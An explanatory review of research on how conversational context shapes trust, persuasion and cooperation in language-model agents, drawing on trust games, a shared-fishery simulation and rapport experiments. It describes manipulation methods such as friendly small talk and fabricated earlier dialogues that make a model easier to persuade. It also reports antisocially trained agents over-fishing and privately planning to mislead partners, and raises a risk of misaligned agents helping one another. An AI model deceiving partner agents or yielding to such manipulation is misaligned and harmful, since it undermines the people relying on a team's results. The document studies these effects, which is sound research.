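# How conversational context shapes trust and cooperation in language-model agents

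## What a model knows about its partner, and how trust is measured

A language model is a program that reads text and produces more text. Developers can also set one up to act by making choices, using tools or exchanging messages, and it is then called an agent. Agents increasingly have other agents as partners, for instance in teams that write software or carry out research. How well such a team works depends partly on when its members rely on one another, when they put the common result ahead of their own, and when they stop to check. Researchers study these choices mostly with games from economics. They vary the context, which is all the text the model has when it produces its next output, and observe what the model does.

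### A partner made of text

Unlike a person, a language model has no memory of past meetings with a colleague unless the text it is given supplies one. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on the company's Claude models, describes the service as stateless by default, meaning that it keeps nothing between requests and the developer resends the full conversation each time. A newer feature, in beta testing, lets the service hold the conversation for the developer, still as text, but the hold expires five minutes after the last request, and the service deletes the conversation within an hour of its last use.

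Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) explain in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* that an experimenter who wants one model to trust another more has to change either the dialogue so far or the standing instructions, because the model has no other access to its past with the partner. When both are empty, the model still has a default way of treating strangers, which it learned from human writing and from further training to follow instructions.

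A model can also process only a limited amount of text at once. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, explains that ChatGPT shortens conversations that exceed this limit, prioritizing the newest and most relevant parts. The user may not know which parts the model can still see. A model could therefore lose the record of a promise that its partner broke early on.

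Several hands can write the text that stands for a partner:

| Part of the context | Who can write it | What it might hold about a partner |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt: instructions placed before the conversation | Whoever runs the model | "You have worked with this agent for years" |
| Earlier messages from the partner | The partner, or whoever assembles the request | Greetings, promises, arguments |
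| The model's own earlier messages | The model, or a developer writing in its name | Past agreements and replies |
| Records of past moves | The program or experimenter that logs them | What the partner did in each earlier round |
| Stored notes | The model in an earlier session, or anyone with access to the store | A summary of past dealings |
| Reports from others | Third agents or people | Warnings and recommendations |

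The messages in a model's context may not come from their apparent authors. Anthropic's guide tells developers that they can write earlier messages in the model's voice. In part of their work, Buyl and colleagues scripted six friendly dialogues, with three turns per agent, and placed them in the context as though the two agents had already talked. The text itself does not show the model that it never had the conversation.

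The label on a message also affects how much authority it has. OpenAI ranks its own system messages first, then the developer's messages, then the user's, and a lower-ranked message should not override a higher one. (The term "system prompt" here covers the first two.) Tool output, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority by default, so the model should treat them as information rather than instructions. The scheme has no label for another agent. In the experiments by Buyl and colleagues, each agent received the other's words as a user message, which gave the partner a user's authority to give instructions. Under OpenAI's scheme, the same words would have had no such authority by default if they had arrived as tool output, although OpenAI says its deployed models do not yet fully follow the document that sets out these rules.

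### Trust, trustworthiness and cooperation

Trust here means choosing to depend on a partner at some risk. The trustor makes this choice, and the trustee is the partner it depends on. Trustworthiness is how far the trustee reciprocates. A trustor can trust a partner that is not trustworthy, and in people, trust and trustworthiness also seem to have different motives. Johnson and Mislin, in *Cultures of Kindness*, a pooled analysis of trust experiments in 29 countries, cite evidence that people trust largely because they expect something back, whereas trustworthy behaviour comes partly from kindness that expects nothing in return. Cooperation means choosing the action that is best for the group when another action would bring the chooser a greater immediate benefit. It does not require trust, since an agent may cooperate on principle or because it is following its system prompt.

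The trust game measures trust in one player and trustworthiness in the other. *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced it as the "investment game". A sender has 10 dollars and may pass any part of it to an anonymous receiver. The experimenter triples the amount passed, and the receiver decides how much to return. If the sender passes 6 dollars, the receiver gets 18. If the receiver then returns 9, the sender ends with 13 dollars (the 4 it kept plus the 9 returned) and the receiver ends with 9. Together they hold 22 dollars, compared with 10 if the sender had passed nothing.

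A sender who passes *x* dollars and gets *y* back ends with 10 − *x* + *y* dollars. The sender therefore gains only if *y* is larger than *x*, which means the receiver must return more than a third of the tripled sum, 3*x*. The amount sent measures trust, and the share returned measures trustworthiness. If both players cared only about money and knew this about each other, the receiver would keep everything, and the sender, expecting this, would send nothing.

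In the prisoner's dilemma the two players stand in the same position. Each chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. A typical set of payoffs, with player A's points first, is this:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A scores more by defecting whatever B does (5 points instead of 3 if B cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if B defects), and the same is true for B. But if both defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A single move in this game is harder to interpret than a transfer in the trust game, because a player who defects may expect the partner to defect, or may expect the partner to cooperate and plan to exploit it.

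The public goods game extends the problem to a group. In *The determinants of trust*, Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024) ran a version with people in six countries. Each of four players had 10 units and could put any of them into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. Each unit put in brings the group 1.6 units but returns only 0.4 to the player who gave it, so the group does best when everyone gives everything, but each player does better by keeping their units.

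### How people play the trust game

The 1995 experiment had 32 pairs of students. Thirty of the 32 senders passed some money, and the average was $5.16, slightly over half of their $10. Five sent all $10. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a teaching summary of the study, reports that 28 receivers were sent more than $1. Of these, 12 returned $1 or nothing, and another 12 returned more than the sender had sent. On average, the senders lost 50 cents.

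Berg and colleagues also ran a second treatment, in which new players first read a report of what the 32 pairs had done. This is an early case of showing a trustor a record, although the record described strangers rather than the trustor's partner. The amount sent barely changed, rising to $5.36, and the difference was not statistically significant. Receivers returned more, and the senders' average 50-cent loss became a gain of $1.10.

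Later studies have also found that senders give about half their endowment on average. Kovacs and colleagues cite 50% from a pooled analysis of 84 experiments and found 60% among their own 7,236 participants, whom they chose to represent the adult populations of Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their receivers returned 34% of the money available. That figure is not comparable with the one-third return at which senders break even, because the money available included 10 units that the receivers already had.

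The average amount sent varies widely between studies. In *Cultures of Kindness*, it ranges from 31% to 76%, and Johnson and Mislin attribute about 40% of the variation to differences in experimental procedure. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* reports two experiments in which people sent 29% and 38%. In *Trust games*, a larger analysis of 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants, Johnson and Mislin (2011) found that the amount sent depends on whether payment is random and whether the partner is simulated. Language models usually play for imaginary money against a program, so sending 60% does not show that a model is more trusting than people.

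### The trust game comes to language models

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, had language models play the game to see whether agents could stand in for people in social science. They tested GPT-4, several older OpenAI models, and openly available Llama 2 and Vicuna models of various sizes. Each model played 53 characters, each with a name, age, job and background written by GPT-4. Before choosing how much to send, the model wrote out the character's beliefs, desires and intentions. In the basic game, the receiver started with nothing, as in the worked example above, and had no history with the sender.

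Nearly all the models kept within the 10-dollar limit, and most of the amounts they sent were above zero. The written reasons matched the amounts. One character with a strong belief in human goodness gave all 10 dollars, while an analyst who noted that he knew nothing about the other player gave 5. Xie and colleagues take this match as evidence that the models did not send random amounts. It is decent evidence, though a reason can match a choice without having produced it. The two characters had the same information about the receiver, so the example also shows how much a model's trust can depend on the description of the character it plays.

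A more telling test compared the trust game with a dictator game, in which the sender's gift is still tripled but the receiver cannot return anything. The difference between the amounts sent in the two games shows how much of the gift depends on hope of a return. GPT-4 sent an average of $6.90 in the trust game and $6.30 in the dictator game, while people in an earlier study sent $6.00 and $3.60. Xie and colleagues count GPT-4 as closely aligned with human behaviour here because both send more when the receiver can return money. But the prospect of a return accounts for about 9% of GPT-4's gift, compared with 40% of the human gift, so most of what looked like trust in GPT-4 was money it would have given anyway. Smaller models such as the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 did not send more in the trust game than in the dictator game.

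In further tests, Xie and colleagues found that agents favoured human partners over other agents, and that explicit instructions lowered trust more easily than they raised it. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the amounts are weak evidence about current systems. The design and the problem that the dictator game exposed are less dated.

### Four ways to measure trust

The simplest way to measure a model's trust in its partner is to ask the model. Buyl and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 an 18-item questionnaire that psychologists developed for people in close relationships. It asks whether the partner is dependable, whether its conduct is predictable and whether one could face the unknown with it. A standard complaint about such surveys, in people as well as models, is that respondents have nothing at stake. Johnson and Mislin make this objection and add that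 respondents may not agree on whom the question is about. People's answers still carry some information, since Kovacs and colleagues found that those who reported more trust in others also sent more money. Models are also prone to sycophancy, a tendency to say what the other party seems to want to hear. In Buyl and colleagues' design the trustee asks the questions, so polite replies can't be told apart from trusting ones, and the questionnaire scores were a poor guide to what the models did.

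The amount of money sent is harder to fake with politeness, but it reflects generosity as well as trust. This is true of people as well as GPT-4. In the study by Kovacs and colleagues, how much people gave in a dictator game predicted the amount they sent better than the return they expected did. Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov point out in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (2006) that human senders lose money on average in study after study, so if they send it purely as an investment, they repeatedly invest badly. Another weakness is that models have no real money at stake. Buyl and colleagues raised the budget from 10 dollars to 1,000 and 100,000 in some of their 36 game prompts, but a model has no spendable money to lose at any of those levels.

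Measuring how easily the trustor is persuaded comes closer to the harm that misplaced trust could do. The trustor first answers a question with no partner present. The trustee then sends one message arguing for a different answer, and the experimenters count how often the trustor switches. Buyl and colleagues used 434 disputed yes-or-no questions and 1,225 comparisons between politicians. They kept the wording of each argument the same across conditions, so any rise in switching had to come from the surrounding context. However, the raw switching rate is not a measure of trust. With no attempt to build trust beforehand, the argument changed about 36% of GPT-4o's answers and 78% of Gemini's on the disputed questions. Some of these changes may be sound revisions in response to a good argument, and some may result from weak attachment to the first answer.

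A fourth method lets the trustor pay to verify the partner's work before relying on it, and counts the checks it skips. This suits agents that share a task, because reliance then has a consequence within the task. A model may also skip a check because the price is too high or because it overlooked the option, so researchers need to compare its choices when only the partner changes and the price stays the same.

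Later experiments have also given the trustor information about its partner. In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025) had models play ten rounds with a program that always returned the same share of the tripled sum. They cleared the conversation after each round and gave the model only the average of its partner's past returns. When the program returned half, a sender who passed everything each time would finish with 150 dollars and one who passed nothing would finish with 100. Under instructions to maximise profit, OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini earned 67% of the possible total, the same as a sender who never sends, while DeepSeek-R1 earned 90%. In a published extract of its reasoning, o1-mini treats the game as a single round and concludes that the receiver will keep everything. Under instructions to be helpful, the same model earned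 89%. A low transfer can therefore reflect how a model interpreted the rules or its instructions rather than its judgment of its partner.

Other researchers put a conversation before the choice, as Buyl and colleagues did, or have agents work together on tasks where one agent can use, check or discard the other's work.

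## What a model expects of a partner it has never dealt with

A model must already have some way of treating its partner before a conversation or a record can change it. In a trust game, a sender whose context contains nothing about the receiver still has to choose an amount to send, and the choice usually depends partly on a guess about how much the receiver will return. That guess is a prior, a belief held before seeing the evidence. The amount sent is only a rough guide to the model's prior, because generosity and instructions also affect the amount.

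### What models send to strangers

In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) had the public chatbots ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (now Gemini) play single-round games. Both players started with 12 points, and the sender could pass 0, 4, 8 or all 12. Each model played between 600 and 700 games under each instruction. With no instruction about what sort of player to be, all three models sent about half their points, as did the 82 women in an earlier laboratory experiment used for comparison.

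The models' average choices match people's more closely than their overall behaviour does, because people's choices varied about twice as much as those of any one model. Each model also played both sides of 30 games at a time within one conversation, so several hundred games provide less independent evidence than the same number played by several hundred people.

A one-word change of character moved the amounts a long way:

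| Instruction to the sender | ChatGPT-4 | Claude | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about half | about half | about half |
| Play a selfish player | 23% | 20% | 49% |
| Play an unselfish player | 73% | 87% | 66% |

Across all their games, Ou and colleagues found that the assigned character mattered 2 to 2.5 times as much as which model was playing. The character's effect also varied between games. As a selfish player, Claude sent 20% in the single-round game, opened with 66% when it knew there would be six rounds, and opened with 18% when a die roll could end the six rounds early. The two longer games are nearly the same, and it is hard to think of a selfish strategy that would lead to such different opening amounts.

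The researchers ran these games between November 2023 and January 2024, so the amounts are out of date. They still help interpret the earlier result from Xie and colleagues, whose GPT-4 sent a median of 70% while playing its 53 characters. ChatGPT-4 reached that level here only when told to be unselfish, so playing a detailed character evidently affects how a model treats a stranger.

Researchers found early on that language models are sensitive to how a game is presented. According to Ou and colleagues, Lore and Heydari reported in 2024 that ChatGPT-4 responded more to the rules of a game, while Llama responded more to the story around it.

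Slightly newer reasoning models responded even more strongly to their instructions. In the ten-round games that Li and colleagues ran, one of the programmed receivers never returned anything, so the amount a model sent can be calculated from its earnings. o3-mini sent nothing when told to maximise profit. When told to be risk-seeking, it sent its whole endowment in every round and finished with nothing, although it could see that the average return so far was zero. The same change in instructions raised the share of its money that DeepSeek-R1 sent from about 7% to about 43%.

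The models' first-round reasoning, written before any money had come back, suggests where their guesses come from. In one extract, o3-mini cites its lack of history with the receiver and its inability to check the receiver's intentions, and keeps everything. DeepSeek-R1, under the same instruction to maximise profit, calculates that it breaks even if the receiver returns one third, adds that people in experiments often return more, and sends all 10 dollars. In another extract, DeepSeek-R1 reasons backward from the last round, where the receiver has no reason to return anything, and concludes that cooperation will break down in every round. The same model can therefore start from what people are known to do or from what a purely selfish player would do, and the amount it sends depends heavily on which it uses.

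### Recovering the expectation from repeated guesses

A single prediction from the model may depend on the example in the question, though asking for one seems simpler than watching the model spend. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, address this by feeding each answer into the next question. The method, iterated in-context learning, comes from research on how people pass information along a chain. After enough retellings, the message reflects the tellers' assumptions more than its original content.

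The procedure starts with an arbitrary share of the money that receivers return, say 0.9. A program simulates five past exchanges in which senders passed 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 dollars. The receivers got three times as much, 75 dollars in total, and returned each dollar with a probability of 0.9. The model sees these five exchanges and predicts the share a receiver will return in a new one. The program then replaces 0.9 with the model's prediction, simulates five new exchanges, and shows the model only those. The procedure ends after 30 such steps.

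Each prediction depends only on the one before it, which makes the sequence a Markov chain. To see why it forgets the 0.9, suppose the model's prior is worth *a* imaginary dollars that receivers returned and *b* that they kept, all seen before the experiment began. (This is the Beta distribution that Yan and colleagues assume.) If receivers then return *k* of the 75 real dollars, the model's best estimate is

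(*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + 75).

On average, *k* is 75 times the previous estimate, so each step multiplies the distance between the estimate and the prior's average, *a* / (*a* + *b*), by 75 / (*a* + *b* + 75). The pooled human experiments that Yan and colleagues use for comparison have an average return of 0.372 and a standard deviation of 0.114, which corresponds to an *a* + *b* of about 17. A model that had this prior and started at 0.9 would move on average to 0.80, then 0.72, then 0.66. After 20 steps it would be within 0.01 of 0.372.

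The chain recovers the prior's average more reliably than its spread. The spread is correct only if the model draws each answer at random from its updated beliefs. If it always gave its best estimate, the answers would have the same average but be too close together, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 in this example instead of 0.11. Yan and colleagues ask for a single prediction and leave some randomness in how the model generates it, so the model may be doing something between random draws and best estimates.

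The experiments covered 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026, with 30 chains from each of nine starting shares. Most chains settled within 20 steps. GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the human distribution. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns than people actually make. The predictions from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B formed two separate peaks.

Small differences between these priors could have large effects on how much a profit-seeking model sends. It should send everything if it expects a return even slightly above the break-even point of one third, and nothing if it expects slightly less. The human average of 0.372, at which each dollar sent earns about 12 cents, is not far above that point.

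There is some evidence that the recovered prior guides what a model does. Yan and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 one past exchange, put the model in the receiver's position, and used different priors to predict the share it returned. The typical error was 0.119 with the prior from the chains, 0.127 with the human prior and 0.161 with a prior that treats every share as equally likely. The prior from the chains was therefore clearly better than the uniform prior, but only slightly better than the human one. The test covers how much the model returns, not how much it would send based on its expectation. Since the prompt tells the model to imagine being a behavioural economist studying pairs of players, its answer may also partly reflect published experiments it has memorised. The model might expect something quite different of another agent on a shared coding task.

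### Training a different expectation

If a model's priors come from its training text, changing that text should change how the model treats strangers. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested this in *Social Priors* by training separate copies of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, on four sets of documents about the people who use AI assistants. Another language model wrote the documents in formats such as news articles, research papers, policy briefs and forum threads.

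All four sets drew on the same 1,625 scenarios, such as a researcher asking an assistant to survey a field. Each document had a counterpart in every other set with the same task, setting and format, and only the motive differed. In the prosocial set, most users want to help others, and researchers review the literature to make findings accessible. In the antisocial set, most users want an unfair advantage, and researchers use their reviews to hide contrary evidence and mislead funders. In the two control sets, users pursue legitimate goals of their own or just want the task done. Each set held about 12,000 training documents, or roughly 11 million words.

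Each copy came to agree with how its own documents described users. The antisocial copies also reported less trust in people in general and rated the world as less good and less safe.

In the trust game, the researchers asked each model, in a separate request, how much it would expect back if it sent everything. With no record of the partner, the prosocial copies expected more than the antisocial copies did from an unfamiliar person, a regular user of AI assistants and an AI agent. The gap was widest for AI users. The prosocial copies also sent more to people and AI users, with a smaller difference for AI agents.

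However, both kinds of copy sent more to strangers than the original Qwen did, even though the antisocial copies reported less trust. Something about the extra training raised transfers regardless of the motives described in the documents. Comparing the two kinds of trained copy is therefore more informative than comparing either with the original.

### The same record under different priors

Kumar and colleagues then gave the models a record of how the partner had treated earlier participants. In some conditions a random device decided how much came back, with the same amounts in its record as a person had in theirs. The average amounts sent after ten recorded exchanges were these:

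| Who decides the return | Record | Prosocial copies | Antisocial copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Generous | about $8.60 | $7.30 |
| An AI-assistant user | Generous | about $8.60 | $3.70 |
| A random device | Generous | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| A person | Exploitative | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| A random device | Exploitative | $5.40 | $7.19 |

The antisocial copies' distrust depended on whether a person or a device controlled the return. They sent almost nothing to a person with an exploitative record but most of their money to a device with the same record. Reluctance to enrich other people would not explain this difference alone, because the other participant still received whatever the device did not return.

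It isn't obvious which amount in that comparison is the mistake. If the record predicts future returns, it is unwise to send $7.19 to the device and sensible to keep the money from the person. Perhaps the antisocial copies blamed poor returns on luck when the partner was a device and on character when it was a person, a distinction a sensible trustor might make. But the prosocial copies saw the same records and sent only about a dollar more to the device than to the person.

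The two kinds of copy differed more after a longer record of exploitation. After three exploitative exchanges, both sent nothing. After ten, the antisocial copies still sent almost nothing, while the prosocial copies sent $4.30. The learning model that Yan and colleagues use predicts the opposite, because in it more evidence brings different priors together. Two priors 0.30 apart, each as firm as the human one, would be only about 0.06 apart after five exchanges worth $75. The training must therefore have affected how the copies interpreted the record, as well as their priors.

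Seven more bad returns are a poor reason for the prosocial copies to become more generous, though one could call these copies more forgiving. Part of the $4.30 may come from a quirk in how a retrained model handles a longer prompt. Kumar and colleagues caution that a transfer alone does not show misplaced trust, since it may be a gift.

The copies' choices also didn't always match their expectations. When an AI user had a generous record, both kinds of copy expected to get back about $15 if they sent all $10. That would be a $5 profit, yet the antisocial copies sent only $3.70. Low expectations can't explain this, at least judging by the forecasts they gave when asked. A developer who checked only the model's predictions would have missed the problem.

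The antisocial copies may have discounted the record as possibly fake. When Kumar and colleagues marked a person's record as "platform-verified", substantial differences between the copies remained, which suggests that distrust of the record is not the whole explanation. The test is not conclusive, because the label is also only text in the context, and a model that discounts the record has no independent reason to accept the label.

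### What carried over to a second model

The researchers repeated the experiments on OLMo-3.1-32B, another open model. The prosocial copies again sent more to an unfamiliar person ($3.40) than the antisocial copies ($1.10). The original OLMo sent $2.30, so antisocial training reduced transfers, which it had not done in Qwen.

The antisocial OLMo copies sent about a third as much as the prosocial ones but expected slightly more back ($13.20 against $12.60). With an exploitative record, they sent more to the device than to the person ($3.50 against $1.50). But the prosocial copies sent the device $6.50, so the antisocial copies trusted the device less as well. In Qwen, the antisocial copies trusted the device more than the prosocial copies did. Antisocial training reduced transfers to people in both models, but only the Qwen results support the idea that it leaves trust in devices untouched.

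### From suspicion to broken cooperation

The trained expectations also changed how the Qwen copies interpreted ordinary requests. The antisocial copies attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, while no other model did so for more than 2%. The researchers then put five earlier requests from the same user into the context. For requests that could serve good or bad ends, the other models suspected bad intentions 26 to 29 percentage points more often after an exploitative history than after a helpful one. The history made no difference to the antisocial copies. They already suspected 99% of these requests, so an exploitative history could hardly raise the figure, but a helpful history did not lower it either. Despite their suspicion, they helped with malicious requests more than the other models did.

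Kumar and colleagues studied cooperation over time using a simulated fishery. Five agents share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and discuss it. The remaining stock then doubles, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, the lake refills completely. When all five agents ran the original Qwen, the fish stock lasted the full 12 months in all five runs.

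When an antisocial agent replaced one of the five agents, none of 15 groups reached month 12, and the lake lasted 3.7 months on average. The antisocial agent caught an average of 23.3 tons in the first month, before the others had done anything to provoke it, and in every run its private notes for that month included plans to mislead them. With a prosocial replacement, 14 of 15 groups lasted the year. Yet groups of only prosocial agents lasted the year in just 6 of 15 runs, so the kinder view of people did not make the original model a better cooperator. Some agents still failed to answer in the format the simulation needed, which may account for part of that result. Half of the original OLMo's groups also collapsed.

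The fishery doesn't prove that expecting exploitation makes a model stop cooperating, because an agent that takes 23 tons and plans its excuses may have learned to exploit others rather than to fear exploitation. The antisocial copies also scored highest on measures of manipulative and callous traits. Kumar and colleagues partly address this concern by writing new antisocial documents that left out descriptions of how AI assistants behave, and the groups still collapsed. Training on texts about misbehaving AI did less damage, with 5 of 15 mixed groups lasting the year, and produced a different pattern of beliefs. The documents' portrayal of people therefore seems to be what mattered, but it is still unclear whether the model took that portrayal as a warning about others or as an example to follow.

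Real training data is far less one-sided than this. The researchers deliberately made the contrast sharp, and when they asked current frontier models what people use AI for, every model gave the largest share to legitimate self-advancement. But even a small share of antisocial documents can have an effect. When they made up 1% of the training text and web text made up the rest, agreement with their account of users rose to 64%, from 13% with web text alone.

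### What a partner's description changes

A model can judge a stranger partly by category, so a few words about who a partner is can change how the model treats that partner, without any retraining. Yan and colleagues also varied the description of the player in the trust game and found that GPT-4.1's expectations changed with it. Two ratings used in stereotype research, how warm and how competent a kind of person seems, predicted the changes well. In the Qwen experiment, the words "AI-assistant user" cut the antisocial copies' transfers roughly in half, even though the record was unchanged.

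When the partner is another model, the description may also affect how much the first model considers the partner's welfare. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, defines welfare regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm another for the other's own sake, regardless of its usefulness. The study tested Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in seven settings where models worked with or on other models.

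Opus 4.8, Anthropic's own model, showed the most regard overall, followed by Kimi K3. It was the most likely to support a subagent (an agent working under its direction) that expressed distress, and to build protections into experiments it designed on other models, such as a tool that let them leave an interaction. Both Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for models of their own family than for others. Opus 4.8 also showed more regard when the other model was larger, when it expressed more distress and when helping required less sacrifice.

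Regard of this kind differs from trust, because a model can spare another agent harm without relying on it for anything. Similarly, GPT-4 gave away money in the dictator game that it could not get back. The two are easy to confuse in an experiment that measures only how much one agent gives another. They also call for different evidence. A partner's membership of the same model family might be a fair reason to expect it to behave similarly, but its size or distress has little bearing on whether it will do its share of the work. If models favour their own family, experiments that pair a model with a copy of itself may overstate how well it would cooperate with another company's model, at least when it knows which model it is facing.

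Cassel and colleagues call what they measured "apparent regard" because behaviour that looks considerate may have other causes. For example, a model that writes protections into an experiment may be following a habit of good research practice. The researchers see both benefits and risks in the disposition, since it could encourage useful teamwork but could also make misaligned agents more willing to help one another.

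## Friendly talk and stated relationships

A partner can influence a model by chatting with it before asking for anything. Rapport here means friendly conversation unrelated to the decision that follows. A chat about digital art doesn't show a model whether its partner will repay a loan or argue honestly, so a careful model should treat the partner much as it would a stranger. If a system prompt says that the two have worked together for years, extra trust is easier to justify, because whoever wrote the prompt may know something the model does not.

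In July 2025, Buyl and colleagues tested both friendly talk and stated relationships on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The final version of the study appeared a year later and covers the same three models. The researchers do not claim that the models trust one another in a psychological sense.

### How the researchers built trust

In each trial, the trustor and the trustee ran on the same model. The trustee's job was to win the trustor's trust, and the researchers scored only the trustor's answers.

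In the small-talk treatment, the trustee received a moderator's message with instructions to build rapport with another AI and open with something friendly. The two took turns until each had written three messages. The trustor received no explanation and saw only what looked like a user starting a conversation. The trustee's instructions came in eight versions. Six each suggested one style (asking questions, humour, empathy, compliments, offers of help, or sharing something personal), one combined all six, and one gave no advice. For each version, 50 conversations were generated in advance and one was drawn at random for each test question, so the trustee could not steer the chat towards the question.

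The second treatment used the researchers' six scripted dialogues. In three, the pair already know each other, as partners planning a podcast, teammates in an online game, or therapist and client. In the other three, they chat about the news, their backgrounds or their interests.

The remaining treatment used system prompts, rather than conversation, to describe the partner to the trustor. One of the five prompts described the partner only as another language model. The others described it as a deeply trusted colleague, a long-time collaborator, a more experienced mentor or a trusted confidant. Buyl and colleagues tested each prompt alone and again with small talk, which brings the total to 24 variants.

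The effect of a variant is how much more likely it makes the most trusting answer. If *t* is that answer, *q* the question, *h* the conversation so far and *s* the system prompt, the effect is

*P*(*t* | *h*, *q*, *s*) − *P*(*t* | *q*).

Each *P* is the probability that the trustor gives answer *t* when its context contains what follows the bar. The second term is the control, in which the trustor gets the same question with no system prompt or earlier messages.

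The researchers took one answer per question, with randomness in the model's output set to zero, and scored it from 0 to 100%. On the seven-point questionnaire, a neutral 4 scores 50% and a 6 scores 83%, so a trustor that moves from 4 to 6 after a chat gains 33 percentage points on that question. In the money games, the score is usually the share of the budget invested. In the persuasion test, an answer scores 100% if it changes and 0% if it doesn't, and the control also includes the partner's argument.

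### What the friendly context changed

The questionnaire, Rempel's trust scale, has six questions each on dependability, faith and predictability. The table shows the control scores and the change in percentage points, averaged over the three models and all variants of each treatment.

| Measure | Control, lowest to highest model | Small talk | Script | System prompt | System prompt and small talk |
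|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependability | 50–58% | −1 | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| Faith | 50–61% | +11 | +9 | +3 | +10 |
| Predictability | 33–50% | +5 | +4 | +1 | +4 |
| Invested, of $10 | 58–79% | +7 | +9 | +11 | +8 |
| Invested, of $1,000 | 42–79% | −3 | +5 | +10 | 0 |
| Invested, of $100,000 | 33–75% | −1 | −3 | +8 | −5 |
| Changed answers, disputed questions | 36–78% | +17 | +13 | +12 | +21 |
| Changed answers, politicians | 23–61% | +8 | +4 | +9 | +12 |

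The 2025 preprint by Buyl and colleagues lists the control scores in threes without naming the models, so it is unclear which model had which score. On the disputed questions, the scores were 36%, 78% and 60%. If they follow the order in which the text introduces the models, GPT-4o scored 36% and Gemini 78%. If they follow the order in the published charts, DeepSeek-V3 scored 36% and GPT-4o 78%.

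High control scores also limit how large an increase a treatment can produce. A model that already changes 78% of its answers can gain at most 22 points, and one that already gives the most trusting answer can only go down. The question of whether the partner is "thoroughly dependable" had this problem because the models rated the partner highly before it had said anything else.

GPT-4o reported much more faith in its partner after small talk or a script. Gemini reported more faith and found the partner more predictable, but rated it less dependable. DeepSeek-V3 answered the trust questions almost the same way whatever came before. One of the faith questions asks about feeling safe facing the unknown with the partner, and a few messages about hobbies are no reason to feel safer.

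Half the questions are reversed, meaning agreement lowers the score. A model that agreed with everything would score 50%, so a simple habit of agreeing can't explain the rise in faith. But a few of the reversed questions are badly worded. One combines the claim that the partner is not very predictable with the claim that people can always be certain how it will act, yet agreement counts as distrust.

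**Money.** Friendly context increased Gemini's investments the most and made little difference to GPT-4o's. With larger budgets, DeepSeek-V3 invested significantly less after the trust-building than in the control. Buyl and colleagues read this as rapport beginning to cause distrust. If so, the distrust may be reasonable, since a stranger who asks for $100,000 after three friendly remarks should arouse suspicion. The averages over all three models fit this reading, since system prompts alone raised investment from the largest budget by 8 points, but the same prompts followed by small talk lowered it by 5.

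Each variant's score at a given budget comes from only 12 games and three models, so one model switching from everything to nothing in one game moves the score by almost 3 points.

The games also measure several things besides trust. Two of the 12 are dictator games, where the investment is a gift. Two others are two-player public goods games, one with the pot doubled and one with it multiplied by five. Whatever the partner does, each dollar invested returns $1 to the investor in the first and $2.50 in the second. A selfish player who trusts no one would therefore lose nothing by investing in the first and should invest everything in the second. Only five games have the trustor hand over money hoping to get it back, and three of those are the same loan at 10% interest with different repayment dates. The remaining three games test whether the players will coordinate or cooperate.

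The effect on persuasion is larger and was measured on many more questions. All the treatments significantly increased how often trustors changed their answers, even though the argument was word for word the same. Small talk worked especially well on DeepSeek-V3. Gemini moved less than the others on the disputed questions, but when its system prompt described a very trusting relationship, it moved the most on the politicians.

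Buyl and colleagues report only overall rates, which don't show whether the friendly context changed firm answers or only uncertain ones, so it is unclear how much the changed answers matter. The 50 politicians include Nelson Mandela and Heinrich Himmler, and it is a worse problem if small talk can change a model's answer about which of them did more good than if it changes an answer about two recent presidents.

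### What the system prompts asked for

Some of the system prompts come close to instructing the trustor to be persuaded. The long-time collaborator prompt describes it as open to persuasion. The mentor prompt, which instructs it to approach the conversation with humility and a strong desire to grow from the other's perspective, had the largest effect of the five, raising changed answers by 20 points on the disputed questions and 17 on the politicians. A model that changes its answer under such a prompt is following its instructions, as its developers trained it to do. The small talk and the scripts contain no such instruction, so they are better evidence that context alone can make a model easier to persuade.

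The prompt that said only that the trustor was talking to another language model changed answers by about 1 point on both sets of questions and left faith unchanged. Buyl and colleagues conclude from this that models need to hear about a specific relationship before they trust a partner more. Their results on money fit that conclusion less well, because the same prompt raised investment by about 12 points at both $10 and $1,000, slightly more than the prompts describing a relationship did on average. Perhaps it made the question look like a game rather than a user's request for money.

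### Why asking a model about its trust can mislead

Small talk made DeepSeek-V3 especially easy to persuade but barely changed its questionnaire answers. A developer who relied on the questionnaire would have missed the effect.

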